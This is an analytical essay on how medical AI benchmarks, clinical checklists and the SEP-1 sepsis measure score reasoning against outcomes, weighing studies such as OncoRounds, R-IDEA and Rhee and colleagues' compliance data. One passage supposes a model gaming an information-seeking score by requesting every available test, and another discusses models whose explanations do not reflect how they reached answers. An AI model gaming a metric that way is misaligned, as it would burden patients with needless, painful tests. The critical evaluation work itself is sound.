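The medical press presented the scores as a general finding about AI and doctors. AusDoc ran the headline *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*. In ICT&Health's *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy said that patients were nowhere near being able to rely on a language model for a safe assessment. The test scores are weaker evidence for this than the coverage implied, though it may well have been true of the models available at the time. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

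### Overconfidence or an artefact of the key?

An examinee who favours −2 and +2 tends to lose marks under this kind of key even if they understand the cases. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview is 5.7 percentage points, or about 43 credits over 750 equally weighted items. In the made-up pair of items, an examinee who chooses the strong option instead of the moderate one loses 0.6 of a credit. At that rate, o1-preview could understand every case as well as GPT-4o and still fall this far behind by choosing the strong option on 71 more items, fewer than one in ten. A modest difference in answering style would therefore be enough to produce the gap, though this calculation doesn't show that it did.

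Response style may also explain part of the gap between the models' scores and the doctors'. Human examinees, from students to practising physicians, tend to avoid the ends of the scale, as panellists do. A model that doesn't avoid them would score lower than a doctor with the same understanding.

Such differences can easily arise because the scale's labels have no probabilities attached. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, then gets a test result that is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' theorem, the chance rises to about 71%. One doctor might rate that change +1 and another +2, even though they agree completely about the patient.

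But the artefact probably doesn't explain everything. One error that McCoy and colleagues describe is a model answering +2 where most panellists answered 0, which is a difference over whether the fact matters at all. The model would lose marks for this under almost any sensible key, although some of the panel's zeros may only mean "not sure". Overstatement can also do harm. A doctor who reads that a finding makes cancer "much more likely" may order a biopsy that she would not have ordered after reading "somewhat more likely".

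The evidence that reasoning training is the cause is weaker. The best model, o3, was a reasoning model, and the models differed in many other ways. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, included the same 750 items in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks and tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning improved nearly all results, and the script concordance items are not among the two exceptions they name.

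One of those exceptions tested whether models could identify questions where none of the offered answers is right. That is somewhat closer to the failure McCoy and colleagues describe, since the model must avoid choosing an answer that the facts don't support. The experiment varied only how much each model reasoned when answering, so it cannot rule out some harm from the training that all the gpt-oss models had received.

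### What rescoring would settle

Warner and colleagues kept the partial credit based on panel votes, so a newer model's total score still depends on both whether it identified the direction in which a fact pointed and how strong a rating it gave. Researchers could separate the two by rescoring the existing answers on a three-point scale, merging −2 with −1 and +1 with +2 for both the panel and the models, and recalculating the credits. On the breathless woman's item, the votes would become 1, 5 and 4, and a model that had answered +2 would get 0.8 instead of 0.2.

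The made-up pair of items shows how the change would affect different kinds of examinee:

| How the examinee answers both items | Average credit, five-point scale | Average credit, three-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, moderate option | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right direction, strongest option | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| "No difference" every time | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| At random | 0.40 | 0.48 |

If o1-preview and the other low-scoring reasoning models matched GPT-4o on the three-point scale, their main problem would be how strongly they express a change. If they still scored lower, they would be getting the direction of the change wrong or reacting to irrelevant facts.

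However, a three-point scale rewards guessing slightly more than a five-point scale does, both in the table and on the real tests where researchers have tried it, and it cannot show whether a model overstates everything. It would therefore help to report the score for answering 0 on all 750 items, which would show how large the artefact is on this test. It would also help to report how often each model chooses −2 or +2 on items where a large majority of the panel chose 0.

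Another approach replaces the votes with a consensus. The *ER-Reason* (2025) benchmark uses script concordance questions based on real emergency-room notes. An emergency physician wrote each case with three to five possible diagnoses. Two others independently judged each step, a third settled their disagreements, and the agreed scores became the key.

Using a single agreed answer removes the oddities of vote shares, but it also hides how much the physicians disagreed. *ER-Reason* compares its agreement levels with those of a similar evaluation in which physicians gave exactly the same score 54% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model scored against a single answer may lose marks for a response that matches one competent physician's judgment but not another's.

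None of these keys can show whether a model is overconfident in the usual sense of being right less often than its stated probabilities imply. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the model for probabilities and compare them with the patients' actual conditions. If a model gives a 90% probability to each of a hundred diagnoses and only 70 are correct, it is overconfident, no matter how many experts would have agreed with it.

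McCoy and colleagues contrasted their results with the high scores that models get on multiple-choice exams, but the keys to those exams have faults too. A practising physician reviewed samples from four such benchmarks for Warner and colleagues and found questions that nobody could answer as written. One asked about a woman's nails and referred to a missing photograph. The answer key for another gave surgical drainage as the treatment for a diabetic man's infected abscess, but the physician pointed out that the man should also have antibiotics.

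Warner and colleagues also found that automatic graders sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the instructions asked for a concise answer. The team rewrote the grading program to accept a letter, the text of the answer or both, but it can still miss a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph.

### Checklists and experienced doctors

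Medical schools also grade practical skills, usually by having an observer tick off steps on a checklist. This can lower experts' scores, because they may take fewer steps.

Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, studied 23 people at a hospital in Connecticut, from medical students to senior specialists. Each put a breathing tube into the windpipe of a newborn-sized mannequin. Four specialists from other hospitals scored videos of the procedures without being told how experienced each participant was. The checklist covered preparation, the procedure and the steps after it, with a maximum score of 18.

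People who had never successfully intubated a real patient averaged 6.3. The average was 10.0 for those with 1 to 29 successful intubations and 13.8 for those with 30 to 100, but only 10.5 for those with more than 100. Johnston and colleagues suggest that experts assess a situation quickly and skip parts of the preparation, perhaps because experience has made them confident. They also mention the possibility that senior staff rarely get to do the procedure any more. They warn that someone who skips the preparation may not be ready if an intubation proves unexpectedly difficult.

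The same specialists gave each person an overall rating, from novice to expert. Johnston and colleagues report that the most experienced people were rated highly, yet the checklist and the overall rating had a correlation of 0.85 across all 23 participants. These findings are compatible because much of the correlation probably comes from the wide gap between beginners and everyone else, so a few experts can lose points on the checklist without changing the correlation much. The specialists also filled in the checklist before giving the overall rating, which may have made the two scores more similar.

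The checklist did reflect something about technique, since it correlated at 0.95 with one grade of how well the person had exposed the opening of the windpipe and at 0.59 with another. But the drop among the most experienced depends on a few people who each made one attempt on a mannequin.

Hodges and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 1999, in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. An OSCE is an exam in which candidates move between stations and deal with simulated patients while an examiner watches. Mahmoud (2023) recounts in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* that experienced physicians scored significantly lower than residents and medical students on the checklists, but significantly higher on broader ratings of their performance. Mahmoud attributes this to beginners collecting a great deal of information in no particular order, while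 experts go straight to what matters. A checklist that gives a point for every question asked will therefore favour beginners.

A checklist can rank students sensibly and still put a specialist below them, so a medical school that examines only students could easily miss this problem. Mahmoud had examiners grade 71 final-year students in Riyadh with both a checklist and ratings of competence, communication, knowledge and empathy. The two scores had a correlation of 0.858, but the students were all at the same stage of training, and one examiner gave both scores at each station.

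Students also adapt to the scoring they expect. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions. They did better on the checklist and worse on the broader ratings. Students who expected the broader ratings asked more open questions and had the opposite results.

Mahmoud cites earlier research in which broader ratings also predicted future performance better than checklists did. However, they depend more on the examiner's own knowledge, and a school would find them harder to defend if a failing student challenged the grade. They are also still judgements of process, so an examiner may be impressed by a confident manner that does nothing for the patient.

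Scores on some checklists do rise with expertise. Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, asked 45 Danish physicians to make an ultrasound recording of the same healthy man's heart. The group consisted of 15 interns with four hours of training, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants with a special interest in the technique. A specialist who did not know who had made each recording graded the images on a checklist worth up to 440 points. The median score was 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. Checklist scores had a correlation of 0.74 with level of expertise, almost the same as the 0.76 for an overall rating.

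The likely reason is that this checklist graded the images rather than the movements used to get them. A consultant who got a clear image by a shortcut lost no points, although any recommended image left out scored zero. A good image is an intermediate outcome on the way to a correct diagnosis. The consultants were also faster, taking a median of 17 minutes compared with 35 for the interns.

When a second specialist graded ten of the recordings, the graders also agreed more closely on the total score from the detailed checklist (0.95) than on the overall rating (0.61). Breaking a judgement into small parts can therefore make it more reliable without penalising experts, provided the parts are things that experts do better.

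Even so, one consultant scored only 109, a point below the median intern. Nielsen and colleagues classified the physicians by position because earlier research had found that neither years of experience nor the number of scans predicted skill in this technique. If the same is true of intubation, some of the people who scored 10.5 may have been intubating badly rather than skipping steps they didn't need. Records of how often they succeed with real babies, and how often they cause harm, could show which explanation is right, whereas counting steps on a mannequin cannot.

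## Benchmarks that grade medical AI on both reasoning and diagnosis

In April 2026, two research groups published tests of how well AI models produce differential diagnoses. One group concluded that models do this badly, and the other that a model does it better than physicians. Much of the disagreement comes from their different scoring rules. Both groups also graded more than the diagnosis, and their data help show when a good reasoning score predicts a good result.

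### Full marks only for a complete list

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 written teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case included questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, along with some miscellaneous ones. The manual offers several options for each question, and more than one can be right. The models answered in their own words, and medical students matched their answers to the options.

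Scoring was all-or-nothing, so a model's failure rate is the share of questions on which it missed a correct option or added a wrong one. Failure rates often exceeded 80% on differential diagnosis, and did so for all 21 models according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*. Failure rates on final diagnosis stayed below 40%.

Yet the same models had an overall accuracy of 0.81 to 0.90. The two sets of figures are compatible if accuracy includes partial credit, which is how *clinical performance of ai models*, an article on the physician Peter Attia's website, interprets them. The article puts accuracy on differentials at about 75%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that judges each option correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would fail more than 80% of six-option lists.

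Scores for the stages are much closer when partial credit counts. In a regression that allowed for differences between questions, accuracy on differential diagnoses was 0.08 below accuracy on choosing tests and 0.21 below accuracy on final diagnosis. Differentials were still the models' weakest stage, but an 80% failure rate makes the weakness look far larger.

Rao and colleagues attribute the failures to models settling on one answer too early, whereas good clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone can't support this explanation, because a model that listed every disease it could generate would fail as often as one that listed only its top choice. Counting missing and extra diagnoses separately would show which mistake the models were making.

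Rao and colleagues say that they did not design the test to compare models with people, and no physicians took it, so nobody knows how often a doctor would fail under the same rule. The researchers left reasoning settings off wherever a model had them, to assess the base models. Even so, models optimised for reasoning did better than the others. On the other hand, the cases are public, so some models may have been trained on them.

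### What the PrIME-LLM score adds

Rao and colleagues combined accuracy on the five kinds of question into a single score, PrIME-LLM, intended to reward balanced competence. To calculate it, they drew five axes from a central point, 72° apart, and marked the model's accuracy on one kind of question along each. Joining the marks produces a five-sided shape. The score is the area of this shape divided by the area for a perfect model.

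The shape consists of five triangles, one between each pair of neighbouring axes. If the accuracies on two neighbouring axes are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the triangle between them has an area of ½ *a*₁*a*₂ sin 72°. For a perfect model, each triangle has an area of ½ sin 72°. The common factor cancels, which leaves

PrIME-LLM = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

The score multiplies a model's accuracies on each pair of neighbouring axes and averages the products. If a model is equally accurate on all five axes, its score is its accuracy squared.

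Squaring produces nearly all of the extra spread in PrIME-LLM scores that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage over plain accuracy. Accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 become 0.66 and 0.81 when squared, so a gap of 0.09 grows to 0.15. The published scores run from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, a gap of 0.14. Squaring also magnifies random error by about the same factor, so it doesn't make two models easier to tell apart. It doesn't change the models' order either, and PrIME-LLM ranked the 21 models almost exactly as accuracy did (a rank correlation of 0.98).

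Uneven performance has little effect on the score. If *m* is a model's average accuracy over the five axes, its score equals *m*² plus the average product of neighbouring axes' deviations from *m*. With the typical gaps between question types in the regression, the second term lowers the score by less than half a percentage point, whatever the order of the axes.

The order of the axes matters for a more lopsided model. A model that gets 50% on two axes and 100% on the other three scores 0.60 if the two weak axes are apart and 0.65 if they are neighbours. A balanced model with the same average accuracy, 80%, scores 0.64, so PrIME-LLM can score an uneven model higher than a balanced one.

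The 80% failure rates are not part of the score. Under the formula, a model with 20% on differentials and perfect marks on everything else would get 0.68, below Grok 4's 0.78. The accuracies on the axes must therefore include partial credit.

### The case for grading every stage

Testing each stage is useful however the results are combined. By the time a model reaches the final question of a teaching case, it has seen the important test results. In a hospital, someone first has to order those tests, guided by a list of possible diagnoses. A model might recognise a torn aorta from a scan report but never have suggested the scan. A benchmark that grades only final diagnoses would miss this weakness, and Rao and colleagues warn that it could also encourage developers to build models that take such shortcuts.

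The study's cases test this only in part, because the model receives the next set of results whatever it has answered. A model that leaves the aorta off its list still receives the scan report. A poor list therefore does little to hurt the model's performance at the next stage, and the study can't show whether better lists lead to better diagnoses.

### A model against physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used a more lenient rule in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians graded each differential from 0 to 5, giving a 5 to any list that contained the exact diagnosis. The model included the exact diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and listed it first in 52%.

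Suppose a patient has a torn aorta, and the answer key for the differential lists a torn aorta, a heart attack and a clot in the lungs. A model answers "torn aorta, heart attack, pneumonia". Brodeur and colleagues would give the answer full marks because it contains the right diagnosis, but Rao and colleagues would fail it both for omitting the clot and for adding pneumonia.

The forgiving rule suits a second opinion, where the main question is whether the doctor will think of the right condition. But it doesn't penalize padding, and a doctor who follows up on a long list may order tests the patient doesn't need.

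The study's most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked whether a list came from a person or a model, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table gives the share of patients for whom each list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

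| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model had its largest lead at triage, when least was known about the patient, but that lead over the better physician was only nine patients out of 76. Two physicians from one hospital are too few to represent the profession. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the paper has no analysis of which patients the model gets wrong.

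These results, from two versions of o1 that are now about two years old, are strong evidence that the model could produce good differentials from real, untidy records. They are weaker evidence about patients' health. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency staff often have to decide how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately, and may not need an exact diagnosis to do so. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Narang that good diagnostic performance does not mean that deploying the model will improve care (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026).

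The 2024 preprint had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The published title omits the word "superhuman."

### What a perfect reasoning score rewards

Brodeur and colleagues also graded written reasoning. o1-preview responded to each of the four stages of 20 simulated cases from a teaching programme, and two physicians scored the 80 responses with a rubric called R-IDEA. The model got a perfect score on 78 of them, compared with 47 of 80 for the older GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents.

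In *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, Schaye, Miller and colleagues created R-IDEA to give doctors in training feedback on the notes they write when admitting a patient. The tool has four parts and a maximum score of ten points.

| Part | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 4 | Giving the key risk factors, the main complaint and its time course, and describing the problem in precise medical terms |
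| Differential diagnosis | 2 | Naming more than one relevant condition and explicitly ranking them |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 2 | Citing at least two objective findings |
| Alternatives explained | 2 | Citing at least two objective findings about at least one alternative |

A score of 6 or more counts as high-quality reasoning. Schaye and colleagues derived this threshold from the scores of 252 real notes and from the pass marks and failure rates that four physicians considered acceptable. Only 53% of the notes reached it.

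The raters did not have the patients' full charts. They therefore judged whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate, though Schaye and colleagues expected supervising doctors to check both in practice. Suppose a doctor writes this about a man with chest pain:

> A 60-year-old smoker with high blood pressure has had acute chest pain for two hours. A heart attack is most likely, given his ECG changes and raised troponin. A clot in the lungs is less likely, given his normal oxygen level and lack of leg swelling.

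This note could earn all ten points even if the man has a torn aorta, which it never mentions.

The rubric also rewards people for writing down their reasoning. Schaye and colleagues found that trainees averaged only 0.49 of the 2 points for explaining alternative diagnoses, and thought the trainees had probably just spent less time on this part. A language model can explain every alternative in seconds. Brodeur and colleagues also asked o1-preview for a summary of the problem, a ranked differential and a justification, which closely match the rubric's headings.

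The study also used these cases for a test that depends more on content. For 18 of them, physicians in an earlier study had agreed on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider from the start. Using only the triage information, o1-preview named a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than attending physicians, residents or GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues list this result among the study's limitations.

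With only 18 responses from the model and 18 from attending physicians, the test could easily have missed a real advantage, so it doesn't show that the model and the physicians were equally good. But the physicians' far lower rubric scores are not evidence that they overlooked dangerous conditions more often.

The scores for the physicians and GPT-4 came from a 2024 study by Cabral and colleagues, which also counted mistakes. The Hospitalist summarises the results:

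| | Median R-IDEA score | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 8 | 2.8% |

The residents had the lowest rubric scores and the fewest errors. With 80 responses or fewer in each group, these percentages represent about 11, 10 and 2 flawed responses, so the exact ranking is uncertain. People who write less have fewer chances to make a mistake, which may explain the residents' low error rate. GPT-4 and the physicians had similar diagnostic accuracy despite their different rubric scores.

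Reasoning scores can track diagnosis scores much more closely when graders check the content of the reasoning. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had specialists review 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg and record the correct diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. A jury of three AI models then scored ten models' answers against the specialists'. The diagnosis and reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.85.

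Part of that correlation comes from how the reasoning was graded. The specialists' reasoning explains why their diagnosis is right, so a model that reaches a different diagnosis can hardly match it. The jury also saw the correct diagnosis while grading the reasoning, so it may have partly graded the model's diagnosis instead, as Yan and colleagues' grader did.

### When the model has to ask

In the teaching cases, the model receives information without asking for it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) presents OncoRounds, a benchmark in which the model has to ask. It has 20 difficult cases of blood cancer, which a haematologist wrote from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training. Each case has three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the choice of long-term treatment.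 In each round, the model reads a short description and can request one piece of information at a time, such as a blood count or a genetic test. When it stops asking, it has to give a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

Five copies of GPT-5 Mini compared the answers with expert references and voted on each item, giving half marks for partly correct answers. Average accuracy across 32 models was 56.3%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 68.1%.

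Every model scored lowest on differentials, with an average of 43.6% compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. This supports Rao and colleagues' main finding, even though OncoRounds grades more leniently, giving partial credit and penalising extra conditions only when a list is very long. However, Braitsch and colleagues caution that automatic grading is less reliable for differentials because experts disagree about them more than about diagnoses.

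They then graded the reasoning of the 17 models that reveal their full chain of thought, using Claude Opus 4.6 to score 1,008 traces with an adapted version of R-IDEA. Of these traces, 91.1% reached the threshold of 6. The traces earned 89% of the available points for differential diagnosis, although the models' lists of diagnoses did poorly against the experts' references. The rubric gave credit for considering and ranking a range of conditions, even if they were the wrong ones.

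Braitsch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between rubric scores and accuracy across the 17 models, so models with higher rubric scores tended to be more accurate. Yet they write in the abstract that the rubric scores "decorrelated from accuracy". They seem to confuse a lenient rubric with an uninformative one. A lenient rubric can give nearly every model a high score and still rank the more accurate models higher.

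Reasoning and accuracy did diverge in one comparison. Between the first and third rounds, the average score for the models' answers fell from 58.0% to 51.2%, while rubric scores rose slightly for most models. Some of the fall came from a stricter answer key. In the third round, a model that correctly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia got only half marks if it left out the exact subtype and risk category.

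The correlation of 0.56 is also a rough estimate, since with 17 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. It compares averages for whole models, so a doctor can't use it to judge how far to trust a particular answer. The grades may also be biased towards the grader's own family, as Claude models took two of the top three places for reasoning. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 grades.

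According to Braitsch and colleagues, a model can reason well but answer poorly because each trace can make sense given what the model knew at the time. A model may reason carefully from a blood count and a biopsy, yet get the treatment wrong because it never asked for the genetic test. Someone who reads only the trace may find no mistake in it. The researchers found errors such as fixing on a first impression in only 8.8% of the traces. That figure excludes incomplete investigations because they measured those separately.

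Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results became available. Across all 32 models, the share of information a model requested correlated with its overall accuracy at 0.69. This process measure predicted results at least as well as the reasoning rubric did, but the two correlations come from different sets of models and are too imprecise to rank with confidence.

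Requesting information could help because a model can't use a result it never sees. But some of the correlation may arise because better models both request more information and interpret it better. Researchers could test this by giving weaker models the missing results and measuring how much the models improve.

The measure would probably work less well as a training target. A model could raise its score by requesting every available test, with little penalty in a simulation. Real patients would have to pay for and undergo those tests, including painful ones such as a bone marrow biopsy.

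### Right answers with poor reasoning

Grading only the answer has its own weakness, because a model can be right for a reason that won't hold for the next patient. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives the example of a student who has memorised that elderly people with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well on most exam questions but misdiagnose the patient whose ECG points to a different cause.

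The same paper reports a test of several models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The test measured causal faithfulness, meaning whether the medical facts in a model's explanation actually affect its answer. Correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. A doctor who reads an unfaithful explanation could misjudge when the model will be right again.

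This is a good reason to evaluate more than the answer, but also a reason not to rely on written reasoning. If the explanation had little to do with how the model reached its answer, a high score for the explanation is weak evidence of how the model will do on a different case. An evaluator can test how it does by changing a fact in the case and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

*CLExEval* (2026) tested models on 40 cases of rare disease, hiding varying amounts of information from them, and had physicians annotate 200 reasoning traces. The paper reports a 68.6% mismatch between reasoning and output, in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the trace but not in the final answer. An outcome score would rightly count these as failures, since the patient needs the final answer to be right. The traces would still help a developer see that the model had considered the right disease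 and then dropped it.

A model can also reach the right diagnosis through poor reasoning. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes a rare neurological case that most participants failed to diagnose. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the condition, but its reasoning was incoherent and gave no adequate evidence for the diagnosis. It would get full marks for the outcome but very few for the reasoning. A physician who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to believe the model, so its correct diagnosis might not have helped the patient.

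### A rubric that checks the content

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) try to assess a model's reasoning and check whether it is correct. They define "expressed" reasoning as what a reader can see in the model's response. They do not treat a high score as evidence of how the model reached its answer or of any benefit to patients.

Their rubric has seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, the order and timing of events, uncertainty, safety and communication. Raters score each domain from 1 to 5 using written descriptions and a case-specific key that lists which findings, alternatives and actions matter. The note about the 60-year-old smoker could get full marks on R-IDEA, but under this rubric it would get 1 out of 5 for its differential if the available information had pointed to a torn aorta.

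Several rules address problems that affect other scoring keys. A model that reaches a sound conclusion by an unexpected but valid route still gets credit. Raters judge a differential diagnosis by what was known when the model wrote it, so a sensible list does not lose marks if the patient turned out to have something else. If a model can request information but never makes an essential request, it gets at most 2 for seeking information, however many other useful requests it makes. Raters flag safety-critical errors separately, so that good marks elsewhere cannot offset a dangerous recommendation.

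The rubric takes a lot of work to use because clinicians have to write a detailed key for every case. Even then, a valid method that none of them thought of may lose marks if the raters don't recognise it. One mistake can also lower several scores, so a total would count it more than once.

Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters would agree on the scores or whether the rubric measures what they intend it to. They recommend finalizing the rubric's wording first, then measuring agreement on responses that nobody has scored.

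## Hospital studies of protocol compliance and patient survival

A benchmark for medical AI usually ends with the diagnosis or treatment plan, because nobody treats the patients in its cases. Hospital records show whether staff followed a protocol and whether the patient survived, so researchers can use them to test whether a process score predicts deaths. Researchers have studied this closely for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs.

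### How SEP-1 works

In October 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, began requiring hospitals to report how often they complete a set of steps for sepsis called SEP-1. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, describe the steps:

| Deadline | Step | Patients who need it |
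|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Measure lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen | All |
| 3 hours | Take blood cultures to look for bacteria | All |
| 3 hours | Give antibiotics | All |
| 3 hours | Give 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight | Those with low blood pressure or lactate of at least 4.0 mmol/L |
| 6 hours | Measure lactate again | Those whose first result was above 2.0 mmol/L |
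| 6 hours | Give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure | Those in septic shock whose blood pressure stays low |
| 6 hours | Re-examine the patient's circulation and record it | Those in septic shock |

SEP-1 uses all-or-nothing scoring, so the chart reviewer may stop at the first failure. The deadlines run from "time zero", when the patient first meets all the criteria for severe sepsis. Time zero is hard to establish. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, cite a study of three hospitals in which reviewers agreed on it in only 36% of cases.

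At first, CMS paid hospitals for reporting their SEP-1 results, whatever the results were. A hospital that doesn't submit its quality data loses a quarter of its annual payment increase, according to the rules summarised in CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). In its *FY 2024 IPPS Final Rule Overview for Hospital Quality Programs* (2023), CMS announced that SEP-1 would also count towards pay-for-performance, starting with care reported in 2024 and payments in fiscal year 2026. The pay-for-performance programme withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their scores on a set of measures, so a low compliance rate can now cost a hospital money.

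### Compliance and deaths at four hospitals

Rhee and colleagues reviewed the charts of 590 sepsis patients who came to the emergency departments of four American teaching hospitals between 2019 and 2022. Care met the SEP-1 measure for 335 of them, and 40 of those patients (11.9%) died in hospital. Of the 255 whose care did not meet it, 41 (16.1%) died.

The researchers then compared the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) in the two groups. An odds ratio below 1 means patients with compliant care had lower odds of dying. Each row of the table includes the adjustments from the rows above it.

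| Adjustment added | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.18 |
| Source of the infection | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Severity of illness | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
| Complexity of the case | 1.08 | 0.61 to 1.91 |

The first adjustment matters because the patients whose care failed SEP-1 were older and had more health problems before they got sepsis than patients whose care met it. For example, 31.8% of them had diabetes, compared with 21.5% of the other group. The source of the infection made no difference to the estimate because the two groups had mostly similar infections.

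Adjusting for severity moved the odds ratio closer to 1. Among patients whose care failed the measure, 42.0% were in septic shock, compared with 31.9% of those whose care met it. Patients in shock are more likely to die, and their care is less likely to meet the measure because their doctors have more steps to complete.

The last adjustment used details that clinicians found by reading the charts. Patients whose care failed SEP-1 were more likely to have had no fever or chills before they arrived (53.3% against 36.1%) and more likely to need a bedside procedure such as a breathing tube (22.4% against 12.2%). They were also more likely to be confused or to have another illness at the same time. A confused man with heart failure and no fever takes longer to diagnose than a feverish woman with a urinary infection, and he is more likely to die even if his doctors work equally fast. Most earlier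 studies relied on billing codes or electronic data that don't include these details.

This is good evidence that sicker patients and harder cases account for much of the apparent benefit of compliance. However, the starting figure of 0.60 is uncertain, because the raw death counts give an odds ratio of about 0.71, and a difference that size could easily be chance (*P* = 0.15). The model that produced the 0.60 probably already adjusted for differences between the four hospitals. The last adjustment may also go too far, because if late antibiotics let a patient deteriorate until he needs a breathing tube, adjusting for the tube hides some of the harm done by the delay.

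The confidence intervals are wide because only 81 patients died. If 16% of patients would die without compliant care, the final interval is compatible with anything from about 10% to 27% dying with compliant care. The study therefore can't rule out that compliance prevents many deaths or that it causes some.

The results also differ by type of patient. Among the 214 patients in septic shock, the odds ratio was 0.52 before adjustment and 0.53 after, with an adjusted confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.29. Among the others, it rose from 0.74 to 1.73 after adjustment, with an adjusted confidence interval of 0.74 to 4.01. Compliance may help patients in shock and do nothing for the rest, but the study is too small to establish either. Rhee and colleagues consider their findings most relevant to patients without shock.

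All-or-nothing scoring may hide a benefit. The most common reason for failing SEP-1 was giving too little fluid (31.0% of failures), followed by not repeating the lactate test (19.6%). Late antibiotics accounted for 16.5%, yet earlier studies consistently found that prompt antibiotics are the most important step, particularly for patients in shock. A hospital could give every patient antibiotics within the hour and still score poorly because its staff forget to repeat the lactate test.

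### Studies that find a benefit

The largest study in favour of SEP-1, led by CMS, compared Medicare patients whose care met the measure with similar patients whose care did not. Nguyen and colleagues report that the patients with compliant care were less likely to die within 30 days. Rhee and colleagues object that the study did not match patients on whether they had septic shock. This matters because shock was one of the clearest differences between the groups in their own data.

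Charoentanyarak, Chopetgool and colleagues (2025), in *Completion of the 1-Hour Sepsis Bundle on 90-Day Mortality in Adult Patients*, examined a similar set of five steps, all due within one hour, at a hospital in Thailand. Of the 957 patients who received all five, 34.8% died within 90 days, compared with 41.2% of the 660 who did not. The odds ratio for death was 0.76 before adjustment and 0.75 after (0.60 to 0.92).

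This estimate is much more precise than the one from the four-hospital American study because it is based on 605 deaths rather than 81. However, the adjustment left out the most obvious explanation for the result, that patients with incomplete care had lower blood pressure and more organ damage on arrival. Their average SOFA score, which rises with the number and severity of failing organs, was 4.4, compared with 3.6 for the other patients. The final model included age, sex, diabetes, liver disease and oxygen level, but neither blood pressure nor the SOFA score, so it is unsurprising that adjustment hardly changed the odds ratio.

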